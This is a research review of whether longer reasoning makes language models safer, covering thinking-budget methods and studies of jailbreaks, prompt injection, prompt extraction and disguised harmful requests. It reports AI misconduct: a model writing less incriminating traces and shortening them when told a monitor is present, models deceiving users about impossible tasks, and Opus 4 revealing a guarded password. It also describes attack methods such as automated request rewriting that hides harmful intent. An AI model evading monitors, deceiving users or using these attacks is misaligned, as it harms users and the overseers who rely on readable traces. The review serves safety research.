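The measured effect of thinking can depend on how researchers switch it off, though switching it off seems the cleanest baseline. Some models have an off switch. With others, researchers insert an empty trace and have the model answer from there, a situation it may not have encountered in training. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested whether models take "some boys play" to imply that not all of them do. With full thinking, Qwen3-8B drew this inference 28 percentage points less often than with its own off switch, and 40 points less often than with a forced empty trace. For a similar inference from the word "or", the two baselines differed by only 3 points. Ding and colleagues also cite work in which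 models kept reasoning in their answers after researchers had disabled the trace.

A token cap cuts the trace short, and if it covers both the trace and the answer, the model may never reach an answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B a total of 256 tokens for school mathematics problems. The trace used all of them, the average answer was zero tokens long, and accuracy was 8.4%. A response cut off this way could still pass a safety test, because it contains no harmful instructions and a careless grader might count it as a refusal.

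To avoid this, researchers usually close the trace at the cap and make the model answer, but the closing words can influence the answer. Qwen3's standard stopping phrase mentions limited time, which might encourage a hasty decision. Kou and colleagues checked for this by closing some traces with only the marker that ends the thinking. At 1,024 tokens, the results for "some" differed by less than 3 points between the two endings.

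Researchers can also make a model think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it is about to end its trace. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) used this method on mathematics problems. One 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.2% in accuracy for each extra 500 tokens at first and lost accuracy beyond 12,000. Accuracy on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while the hardest problems benefited from up to about 8,000. Some of the late loss may come from the word "Wait" itself, which suggests that something is wrong with the answer so far, or from pushing the model past the point where it would have stopped. On a safety test, "Wait" could prompt a model to doubt a refusal as easily as a decision to help.

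Changing the effort setting is closest to what users do, and it has large effects on ordinary tasks. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from effort 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about two and a half times as many tokens. But training may have taught the model to associate the words that state the setting with more than length. If a model refuses more often at high effort, the extra tokens may be the cause, or the word "high" may have made it more cautious from the start. A researcher could separate the two by setting the effort to high and capping the trace at the length that low effort produces.

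A user can also ask for a certain amount of thinking. Verma tested this on the same school mathematics problems. When asked for 256 tokens of thinking, Qwen3-8B used 433 on average. It used 667 when asked for 512, and 735 when asked for 1,024. A larger Qwen model also exceeded the small request and fell well short of the large one. Accuracy barely changed. The models seem to have used roughly as many tokens as the problems required, and Verma advises anyone who needs a firm limit to enforce it with a cap. A study that compares "think briefly" with "think carefully" therefore has to report how many tokens the model used under each instruction, because the amounts may not have differed much.

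### Reading one trace at several points

Running a model again for every thinking budget takes a lot of compute, and two runs may differ by chance. Ding and colleagues used a method that needs less compute. They let the model think once, ended copies of that trace at 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and recorded the probability the model gave to each option at each point. Because the model writes from left to right, its first 512 tokens are the same whether it stops there or continues. Each reading therefore gives the answer the model would have given with that budget, and together the readings show how its decision changes across all the budgets.

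For a safety decision, the options could be to comply, to refuse, or to give a partial answer. Researchers could follow the balance between two of them with a measure that Kou and colleagues used for their two readings of "some":

$$L(t) = \log \frac{p(\text{refuse} \mid x,\ z_{\le t})}{p(\text{comply} \mid x,\ z_{\le t})}$$

where $z_{\le t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the trace. $L$ is positive when the model leans toward refusing and negative when it leans toward complying. A forced choice is still an artificial situation. A model that picks "comply" from a list might, if left to write its answer, add warnings or leave out the dangerous details.

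Testing several thinking budgets can reveal changes that a comparison of two settings misses. With a budget of 128 tokens, Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" from "some" 37 points more often than without thinking. The difference fell to 5 points at 512 tokens, −22 at 1,024, and −28 with full thinking. The model first accepted the everyday meaning and then reasoned its way to the literal one. Someone who compared only no thinking with full thinking would have concluded that thinking steadily makes the model more literal. Safety decisions could reverse in the same way, for instance if a model notices a danger, decides to refuse, and then thinks of a legitimate use.

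The curve also allows a direct estimate of the value of continuing. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, define it at any point $t$ of a trace as

$$\Phi_t - \pi_t - \lambda K_t$$

where $\pi_t$ is the probability that the answer would be correct if the model stopped now, $\Phi_t$ is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues, and $K_t$ is the expected cost of continuing. Suppose that two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If the answer available now is 75% likely to be right in the first trace and 25% likely in the second, the model should stop in the first case and continue in the second. A forecast of the final answer can't distinguish them.

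A model's confidence in its current answer isn't enough to decide when to stop thinking either. *OS-Pruner* (2026) proves that a rule that stops at a fixed confidence level can fall arbitrarily far short of the best possible rule, even with the best choice of level. Ding and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. They had the model think only when it was unsure of its quick answer, but this saved fewer tokens than they had hoped because the decisions it was least sure of were often not the ones that thinking corrected. The firework question may be such a case, since a model could remain unsure of the user's purpose however long it thought.

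Zhou and colleagues estimated the two probabilities. They found 379 points at which a small reasoning model already had the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and let it continue four times from each. Its accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of these points it never lost the answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Even a perfect stopping rule, which knew the correct answers, would have raised this model's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, though it would have saved 39% of the tokens. These figures come from mathematics, where extra thinking usually helps. Safety decisions need their own measurements, with the two kinds of error counted separately.

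They also found that a common way of drawing the curve can mislead. Researchers often plot accuracy only among the traces still running at each length. Easy problems finish early, so the remaining traces belong to harder problems, and the curve can fall even if no answer gets worse. In the same model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy within the traces that kept going rose by 8.5 points, but the loss of the easy problems lowered the average by 16.8. The same mistake can occur in safety tests. If a model refuses openly harmful requests after a few lines, the long traces will mostly belong to ambiguous or disguised requests, and harmful compliance will seem to rise with thinking. Researchers can avoid this by following the same set of requests across all budgets, including requests whose traces have already ended.

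### What to count

The total number of tokens is easy to obtain and determines the cost, but it doesn't distinguish safety reasoning from other reasoning, such as o3's calculation for the firing circuit. Wang treats trace length only as a measure of behavior, because its relation to the model's internal computation is disputed. Token counts are also hard to compare across models, since each model divides text into tokens differently.

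A closer measure is the share of the trace devoted to safety reasoning. This requires a person or another model to label each passage, and the share can mislead when traces differ in length. Forty tokens about harm make up 80% of a fifty-token trace and less than 1% of a five-thousand-token one, though the model may have considered the same points in both. Some of the safety text may also be stock text that the model repeats before every answer. Counting words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of care can also mislead. In Wang's data, traces that ended in wrong answers to the visual puzzles contained more of these words than equally long traces that ended in right ones.

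The measure closest to the theory is how much the decision changes during a trace. De Sabbata and colleagues' reward already uses this measure, crediting a trace with how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. Researchers can follow $L(t)$ through a trace, or sample several continuations from one point and see how much their outcomes vary. They also have to record whether the decision moves in the right direction, since a trace can lead a model to abandon a correct refusal.

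A change in the answer a model gives when stopped may also be temporary, so stopped answers alone can mislead about its final decision. At 90 of their points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that an error had been found and giving a wrong answer. When they stopped the model immediately afterward, it was right only 32% of the time. When they let it continue, it was right 94% of the time, about the same as without the insertion.

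A trace can be useful even if it didn't change the decision. A model that checks a medication question for signs of self-harm and finds none will give the same answer it would have given without checking. The check could still have been worth doing, because it might find those signs in another request. The value of thinking is an average over the requests on which the model might do it, so it can't be measured from a single trace.

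### Hidden traces and computation without text

Many of these methods require access to the trace. When the trace is hidden, outsiders can compare answers at different effort settings and count the tokens that the company bills, but they can't cut the trace at a chosen point or check it for discussion of harm. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company hid traces mainly to avoid pressure to supervise them. Rewarding a model for traces that look acceptable encourages it to leave out whatever doesn't. A secondary reason was to stop other developers from training models on the traces.

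In September 2026 a dispute arose over computation that produces no text for even the developer to read. The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a technique called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, explains that this technique passes the data for each token through the same block of layers several times before the model produces its next piece of text, whereas an ordinary language model passes the data through its layers once. Each extra pass does some of the reasoning without producing any text.

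Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, warned that this could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique much further. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the report had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides had signed a July 2025 position paper that called the ability to monitor traces a new and fragile opportunity.

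The number of loops matters more than whether a model loops at all. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* infers that OpenAI kept the number low enough that Astra can do little more hidden step-by-step computation per token than existing models. Raschka notes that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a visible reasoning trace. A model that does more work per token may need fewer reasoning tokens, but making a model larger has the same effect. Token counts are therefore comparable only within one model. If a new model writes half as much as its predecessor before answering the firework question, it may be deliberating less or doing more computation per token.

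A test that mentions monitoring can change the length of the trace it is meant to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in them and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in the traces, and most of the evidence comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. But in one evaluation, according to a passage of the system card that Gizmodo quotes, merely telling Astra that a monitor was present could lead it to shorten its trace disproportionately.

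Another reason OpenAI can rely less on reading traces, according to Pachocki, is that models have become much more capable without writing out any reasoning. Such a model might recognize the possible explosive in the firework question before it writes the first token of its trace. Switching its thinking off would then make little difference to its decision, as it would for a model that never considered the danger at any setting. The two models would produce equally flat curves, and researchers could distinguish them only by the quality of their answers.

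## Does thinking longer make a model's answers safer?

The most favorable evidence comes from tests in which the correct behavior was clear. Zaremba and colleagues gave o1-preview and o1-mini math problems and told them to ignore any text between two markers. The researchers then filled that space with text designed to make the model output 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Longer attacks worked more often, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate tended toward zero as the models thought longer.

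The researchers varied how much the models thought by requesting more or less reasoning effort, as a developer might do to get better answers to math problems. They did not train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. This matters because developers can't list every attack in advance.

A task closer to ordinary use gave a similar result. The model had to answer a factual question from a web page in which an attacker had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". The attack stopped working in most settings when the model thought for long enough.

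A model that thinks briefly may look safe because it can't do the harmful task. In the mathematics tests, when the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack's success rate first rose with thinking time and fell only later. The researchers believe that a model with very little time could not work out the number the attacker wanted. A model could likewise look safe because it had too little time to work out complicated malicious code.

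### Harmful requests and unclear rules

Results on requests for harmful help were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 StrongREJECT requests with 35 known disguises, and the models' goodness@0.1 score rose almost steadily as they thought longer. They then replaced the fixed disguises with an attacking model that could rewrite each request up to 25 times and learn from its failures. Extra thinking gave little protection against this attacker, which usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking.

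The attacking model often succeeded by removing the harmful purpose from the request. In one case, it turned a request for help hiding a suicide plan into a request for an educational comparison of online privacy tools. The grader still judged the answer against the original request, which the defending model never saw. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute these successes to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policies, under which answering the rewritten request may be correct. If so, thinking longer would only confirm the model's decision to answer. The attacker would still get information relevant to the original purpose, as a bomb-maker might from a good answer to the firework question.

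The researchers' comparison of the model to a judge separates these cases. More time helps a judge apply a clear law, but someone else has to write the law, here the safety rules, and close its loopholes. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack:

1. The model can separate the parts of its input, such as a user's instructions and the text of a web page.
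2. Safety rules exist that state what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows those rules.
4. The model can apply them to a particular case, including one unlike its training examples.

Their experiments show that thinking helps with the fourth condition. They do not address the other three.

o1-preview was harder for human testers to break when it thought longer, though the improvement was uneven. Forty testers tried to get it to produce sexual, illicit, extremist or self-harm content that broke the rules, without knowing which of five levels of thinking it was using. After collecting 20 successful prompts for each level, the researchers tried those prompts at the other four levels.

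| Requested level of thinking | Success rate of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest. Among the top three levels, prompts taken from other levels succeeded at nearly the same rate, with a difference of only about two prompts out of 80. Level 1 was tested on prompts that had succeeded when the model thought longer, and level 5 on prompts that had succeeded when it thought less, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the fall in success rate from 36% to 19%. The average number of attempts doesn't have this problem. It doubled from the lowest level to the highest, though each average is based on only 20 successes.

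Zaremba and colleagues found that attackers can also sometimes make a model skip its thinking or waste it.

### The same question in open models

o1-preview and o1-mini are proprietary and now long out of date. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set thinking budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, closed any trace that reached its budget, and added "Wait" to any trace that ended early.

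Two kinds of attack worked less often as the thinking budget grew. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a document it has to summarize. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, ignored about 35% of these instructions with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. In prompt extraction, the attacker tries to make the model reveal a secret from its system prompt. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time at the smallest budget and 80% at the largest.

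On openly harmful requests, the reasoning budget made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 tokens or 16,000. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning helps less here because harmful requests are inherently ambiguous, but their test set includes requests as plain as how to rob a bank. A difference in the prompts may matter more. In the injection and extraction tests, the prompt stated what the model must not do, and Wu and colleagues credit the gains mainly to these instructions. In the tests with harmful requests, the model had to rely on a rule learned in training.

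These results count only the final answer. When the researchers graded the reasoning traces instead, longer thinking made every kind of attack more successful. One 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model resisted about 90% of planted instructions with 100 tokens of thinking, but less than 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20 to 40%.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose that every token in a trace has at least a probability $p$ of being something the attacker wants, whatever came before it. The probability that a trace of $L$ tokens contains at least one such token is then

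$$P \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ were 1 in 10,000, this minimum would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real traces are less regular, because a model that has settled on refusing may stop producing dangerous content. But extending a trace can't remove what it already contains, so the result doesn't show that the models made worse decisions when they thought longer.

The harm from an exposed trace depends on the attack. A planted instruction that appears in the trace but not in the answer usually does no harm. But a password in the trace is a leak, and so are instructions for making a bomb, even if the final answer is a refusal.

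Hiding the trace reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. In a public competition, contestants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use other software while it thinks may also do damage before it answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write commands inside their traces. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, avoided every unsafe command at 100 tokens but only about 87% of them at 8,000.

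### When the model can't make sense of the attack

Extra thinking helped OpenAI's models much less when the attack was an altered image. Small changes to the pixels, which a person would hardly notice, can make a model misidentify what a picture shows. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that could read images, and the attack succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest level of thinking.

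*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can use thinking to enforce a rule only if it represents the attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it. The paper's "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis" (RICH) predicts that extra computation helps more when the parts of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model that already resists an attack fairly well should therefore gain the most from thinking longer.

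To test this, the researchers compared three related models that had received different amounts of training on attacked images. The attacker had access to each model's parameters and adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "cube" for a soccer ball. As a defense, the researchers added a correct description of the object to the prompt and told the model to trust the text over the image. Repeating the description served as a crude substitute for more thinking. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed.

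| Training on attacked images | No description | Description given five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The lightly trained model also gained more from the defense when the changes to the image were smaller, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis, because the weaker attack left the image closer to the model's training data.

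Repeating a sentence in the prompt is very different from reasoning, but McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern in a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. Thousands of extra thinking tokens per image made it significantly more resistant to attacks only after the researchers trained its image-processing component on attacked images. In a simpler comparison on 200 attacked images, the three models from the first experiment answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised accuracy by 9.5 and 11 percentage points in the two models with attack training. The model without this training gained 6.5 points, which did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

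None of these experiments involved a request for harmful help. If the hypothesis extends to text, a model that has never encountered a similar disguise for a harmful request may gain little from another thousand tokens of reasoning, because it still won't recognize the request as one its rule covers.

### When less thinking was safer

Several experiments found that models gave safer responses when they thought less. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the training data of the same name, tested DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models under four conditions. The model thought as usual, received an empty thinking trace, received a one-sentence trace saying that it could answer without much thought, or had to keep thinking. To keep it thinking, the researchers blocked the end of the trace until the model had tried to stop ten times or had written 10,000 tokens.

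The table gives the share of safe responses, first to StrongREJECT's harmful requests without added disguises and then to disguised requests from the WildJailbreak collection.

| Parameters | Usual thinking | Empty trace | One sentence | Forced to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 19% / 49% | 95% / 93% | 71% / 68% | 31% / 61% |
| 7 billion | 36% / 50% | 100% / 89% | 94% / 64% | 42% / 52% |
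| 8 billion | 47% / 49% | 100% / 97% | 98% / 71% | 61% / 52% |
| 14 billion | 43% / 55% | 100% / 98% | 99% / 81% | 73% / 58% |
| 32 billion | 51% / 57% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 92% | 76% / 59% |
| 70 billion | 55% / 67% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 95% | 87% / 74% |

Models were safest with an empty trace in every row, and least safe with their usual amount of thinking. Forcing them to think longer than usual also made them somewhat safer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an empty trace removes the unsafe reasoning that would lead to an unsafe answer, while a very long one gives the model time to correct such reasoning. The added "Wait" may also have prompted the correction.

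The grading favored the empty trace because Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and the answer together. A model that reasoned about a harmful method and then refused could still fail, while a model with no trace could fail only through its answer. In a separate analysis, they graded traces and answers individually across the DeepSeek family with its usual thinking. On StrongREJECT, 41% of responses were safe in both parts, and another 22% had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. Grading the answers alone would have raised the score with usual thinking to about 64%, still far below the 95 to 100% that the models reached with an empty trace. On the disguised requests, it would have added only about 8 points.

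*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) also compared usual thinking with an empty trace, but counted only refusals as safe. The table gives the refusal rate on the two sets of harmful requests and the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | StrongREJECT, usual → empty | WildJailbreak, usual → empty | MMLU-Pro, usual → empty |
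|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 37% → 80% | 12% → 14% | 39 → 16 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 46% → 89% | 6% → 9% | 58 → 44 |
| s1.1-32B | 49% → 65% | 5% → 11% | 44 → 48 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 89% → 99% | 28% → 89% | 72 → 41 |
| QwQ-32B | 95% → 98% | 11% → 60% | 73 → 48 |

Refusals rose in all five models, but in three of them the refusal rate on disguised requests barely changed. The gain also came with a drop of 14 points or more on MMLU-Pro in four of the five models.

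Both teams tested the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and its scores depended heavily on the grading. With its usual thinking, it scored 55% on StrongREJECT and 67% on WildJailbreak in Jiang and colleagues' study, but 89% and 28% in Zhao and colleagues' study. Jiang and colleagues marked down unsafe traces but accepted any harmless response, even if it wasn't a refusal. The teams may also have used different samples of disguised requests. Both still found that an empty trace made the model much safer.

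The ordinary model that DeepSeek built this one from refused only about 20% of the disguised requests, so removing the thinking did more than restore the older model's behavior. An empty trace may make refusal more likely, for instance if the training data included refusals after empty traces. Neither comparison included harmless requests that look harmful, so the models may have become more likely to refuse any request.

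Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarize each trace, and the reasoning model then answered from the summary. This raised refusals of undisguised requests in four of the five models, but changed the refusal rate for disguised requests by less than 4 points in every model. If length alone had caused the unsafe answers, the summaries should have helped more, so the content of the traces seems to have mattered more than their length, at least for disguised requests.

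### OpenAI's tests of Claude

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) published its results in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. In one test, the model was instructed in its system prompt to act as a mathematics tutor who guides students without giving away the answer, and users tried to talk it into revealing it. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off did far better than Claude Opus 4 with thinking on.

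This result compares two different models, Sonnet and Opus, although OpenAI's summary presents it as Claude doing better with reasoning disabled. OpenAI also compared Opus 4 with thinking on and off, running it 100 times in each of 13 simulated situations that gave it an incentive to deceive people, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible programming task. Opus 4 did worse with thinking on. Across all the models tested, however, OpenAI found no consistent difference between those that reasoned and those that did not.

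The result was the opposite for disguised harmful requests. Both Claude models with thinking on, and OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, resisted them better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason first. This comparison is again between different models, so the training that taught some of them to reason may matter as much as the thinking itself.

One Opus 4 trace shows that correct reasoning does not guarantee a safe answer. The model was supposed to guard a password and respond only to someone who already knew it. When a user asked it to repeat its instructions, the model reasoned that this was a "classic social engineering attempt" and that it should return nothing, but it then revealed the password.

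### Safety by effort setting

An effort setting changes the amount of thinking without an artificial trace, so it gives a more realistic comparison. In one difficult test, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* hides a harmful request by splitting its meaning across several passages of a long document and then asking a neutral question. gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, responded safely 27.0% of the time at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high.

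When the same kind of request appeared in the document in plain words, the model responded safely at least 98% of the time, so the difficulty arose when it had to assemble the request itself. Poor comprehension alone doesn't explain the failures, because the models tested could usually combine harmless passages correctly. After reading the traces, the researchers linked part of the improvement at higher effort to better recognition of harmful intent, which suggests that the extra thinking did more than make the model cautious in general.

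Even at high effort, about one response in five was unsafe. The grading was also lenient, since a response counted as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request.

More effort did not always help in a test of physical safety. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight models controlling agents that moved through a simulated environment. One model, listed as Sol, had a collision score of 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at the highest setting tested. The highest setting therefore appears better than low, which is Sol's default, but worse than medium. Each figure comes from only 36 runs, and avoiding obstacles in real time is a different problem from deciding whether to answer a request.

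### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from where the model gets its rule. Thinking helped most when the prompt stated the rule, as in the mathematics problems and the tests with planted instructions. A longer trace gives the model more chances to check its answer against that rule. With a harmful request, the prompt doesn't state the rule, so the model has to remember it and recognize that it applies. High effort helped gpt-oss-120b so much in the long documents because the model already reliably refused such requests when they were stated plainly. It had trouble connecting the passages to a rule it knew, and extra reasoning can help with that.

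Training also affects what a longer trace contains. OpenAI taught its reasoning models to consider its safety policies, while the smaller DeepSeek models learned from traces written mainly to solve problems. More thinking may give OpenAI's models more time to apply a policy and the DeepSeek models more time to plan the harmful answer. *RAPO* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that safety reasoning made up a larger share of the trace when models refused than when an attack succeeded, and that the share fell as attacks became more complex. But safety training does not ensure that more thinking will help. Wu and colleagues reported only minor changes in refusals of harmful requests across the models they tested, including models trained on STAR-1.

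The experiments also cover different ranges of thinking length. Wu and colleagues started at 100 tokens, so they could not have seen a drop in safety between an empty trace and a short one. Jiang and colleagues found their largest differences at the short end. Their models were safest with no thinking, less safe with a single sentence, least safe with the usual amount, and somewhat safer again when made to keep thinking beyond that. Comparing only the usual amount with extended thinking would suggest that thinking makes models safer, while comparing only no thinking with the usual amount would suggest the opposite.

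In other cases, thinking longer could make little difference. QwQ-32B refused 95% of the undisguised requests in Zhao and colleagues' test, so no setting could have raised that rate much. If a model's decision is largely fixed before the trace begins, as Ri and colleagues suspect, a longer trace will rarely change it.

These experiments measured harmful answers but not needless refusals, so they can't show how much thinking is best overall. Repeating Jiang and colleagues' four conditions with harmless requests that look harmful would show whether an empty trace helps the model recognize harmful requests or only makes it refuse more often.

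## Do ambiguous and disguised requests get enough scrutiny?

Reasoning models tend to think longer about a disguised request than a plain one, but the extra thinking may have little to do with safety. *RAPO* describes an experiment that gave harmful requests to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and measured both the total length of each reasoning trace and how much of it discussed harm or whether to answer.

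The requests came from two collections, *Strata-Sword* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) and SORRY-Bench. *Strata-Sword* has three levels. Level 1 contains plainly harmful requests, including 100 in English, and the higher levels disguise the same requests so that it takes more reasoning to recognize the harm. SORRY-Bench also has plain and disguised requests but doesn't sort them into levels.

| Requests | Thinking tokens | Safety share when the model refused | Safety share when it complied | Harmful-compliance rate |
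|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (plain) | 371 | 55% | 27% | 9% |
| Level 2 (simple disguise) | 712 | 42% | 19% | 36% |
| Level 3 (complex disguise) | 1,096 | 25% | 6% | 58% |
| SORRY-Bench, plain | 596 | 37% | 18% | 34% |
| SORRY-Bench, disguised | 743 | 28% | 16% | 50% |

From level 1 to level 3, total thinking nearly tripled, the safety share fell by more than half, and harmful compliance rose more than sixfold.

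The paper gives only one average trace length per level, so estimating the amount of safety reasoning requires assuming that refusing and complying traces were equally long. On that assumption, the average trace contained about 195 tokens of safety reasoning at level 1, 240 at level 2 and 155 at level 3, while the rest of the trace grew from about 175 tokens to 940. The share of safety reasoning therefore fell mainly because the other reasoning grew, and some of that growth is unavoidable because a complicated disguise takes work to figure out. Among refusals alone, estimated safety reasoning rose by a third, from 204 tokens to 272. Among compliant responses it fell from 101 to 70, though the level 1 figure may come from as few as nine traces.

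The researchers identified safety reasoning by splitting each trace at full stops and counting any sentence that contained one of about two dozen strings, including "harm", "hate", "risk", "cannot" and "should not". This rule counts sentences containing "pharmacy" or "whatever", because those words contain "harm" and "hate", but misses "Someone could use this to build a bomb". More seriously, a model that has decided to refuse will write "cannot" and "should not" as it refuses, so part of the difference between refusals and compliant responses comes from the word list.

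Even a perfect count would not show whether safety reasoning causes refusals. A model that spots the harm at once will probably both write about it and refuse, even if the writing had no effect on the decision. Experiments that change the thinking are better evidence, but raising the effort setting, as in gpt-oss-120b's long-document test, increases every kind of thinking. *RAPO*'s training experiments isolate safety reasoning more closely. After initial fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B complied with 36% of disguised requests from WildJailbreak. Further training that rewarded only suitably detailed safety reasoning lowered that only to 34%. Rewarding only the final response lowered it to 22%, and rewarding both lowered it to 16%. Safety reasoning seems to have helped mostly when training also rewarded the right decision.

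Larger models also handle disguised requests less safely than explicit ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested 15 models, including several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Even without a long document around the request, their average rate of safe responses fell from 100% when the harmful aim was explicit to 52–60% when they had to infer it from separate pieces. GPT-5.2's rate stayed at 76–92%, depending on how the pieces fitted together, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell to 18–33%.

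### How much safety reasoning does a disguise require?

*RAPO* also presents a theorem that the amount of safety reasoning a model needs in order to refuse grows at least in proportion to the number of harmless concepts surrounding the harmful one.

The proof represents each concept as a vector of length 1, with all the vectors at right angles to one another. A request that hides a harmful concept $c_0$ among $k$ harmless ones is their average:

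$$x_0 = \frac{1}{k+1}\,(c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_k)$$

The model gives every input a refusal score and refuses if the score reaches $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1. The harmful concept alone scores $\delta$ and each harmless concept scores 0, so the model refuses a plain harmful request. Disguising the request by surrounding the harmful concept with $k$ harmless ones lowers the score to $\delta/(k+1)$. With three harmless concepts, the score is a quarter of the refusal threshold.

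Safety reasoning raises the score. Earlier theoretical work showed that attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, can in a simplified form imitate learning from examples. The proof treats each step of safety reasoning as one such example, which pairs the harmful concept with the verdict "refuse". If $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment that each example produces, then after $t$ steps the model refuses when

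$$\frac{\delta + \eta\, t\,(1-\delta)}{k+1} \ \ge\ \delta, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad t \ \ge\ \frac{\delta}{\eta\,(1-\delta)}\,k$$

With $\delta$ and $\eta$ both at 0.5, each harmless concept in a disguised request adds two steps to the safety reasoning required. A request with three such concepts needs six steps, and one with ten needs twenty.

The theorem concerns the number of steps and assumes that the task-related thinking around them has no effect. It therefore gives no reason to focus on the share of reasoning devoted to safety, which is what the experiment reported. The estimated amounts of safety reasoning fit the theorem better. If the model writes roughly the same amount however elaborate the disguise, the theorem predicts more failures at level 3, where failures did increase.

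But the proof assumes that every step it counts has already identified the harmful concept correctly, and finding the harm is often the hard part of a disguised request. It also assumes the model keeps judging the original, wrapped request. A model that restated the harmful request in plain words could judge the restatement, which scores $\delta$ by itself, and refuse after one step no matter how large $k$ was. o1 did something like this when it decoded the ROT13 message before refusing.

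The theorem also doesn't cover ambiguous requests. It assumes that the request contains a harmful goal and that harmless concepts can only dilute that goal. In the firework question, however, a detail such as a display license would be a reason to help.

### Three kinds of trace

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, sorts reasoning traces by whether the model treated the decision to comply as difficult, which a count of safety sentences can't show. In a deliberative trace, the model treats whether to comply as an open question and weighs helping against avoiding harm. In an assessment-only trace, the model evaluates the request and may note a risk or a guideline, but treats the decision as straightforward. A minimal trace contains little or no safety reasoning.

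The researchers tested 18 models, eight of which write visible traces. In each of three runs, the 17 main models received 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and 100 harmless ones from OR-Bench, whose requests look harmful enough to provoke refusals. GPT-4o-mini classified 2,844 traces and judged whether each response was a refusal.

| Kind of trace | Share of traces | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average of the two |
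|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | 61% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Assessment only | 18% | 61% | 97% | 79% |
| Minimal | 21% | 59% | 89% | 74% |

The paper calls assessment-only reasoning a "red flag" because it accompanies so many harmful answers. Yet its average accuracy is only two points below that of deliberative reasoning, and its safety calibration is nearly the same (0.58 versus 0.62). The two kinds of trace differ mainly in the errors that go with them, with deliberative traces more often ending in refusal, whether the request is harmful or harmless.

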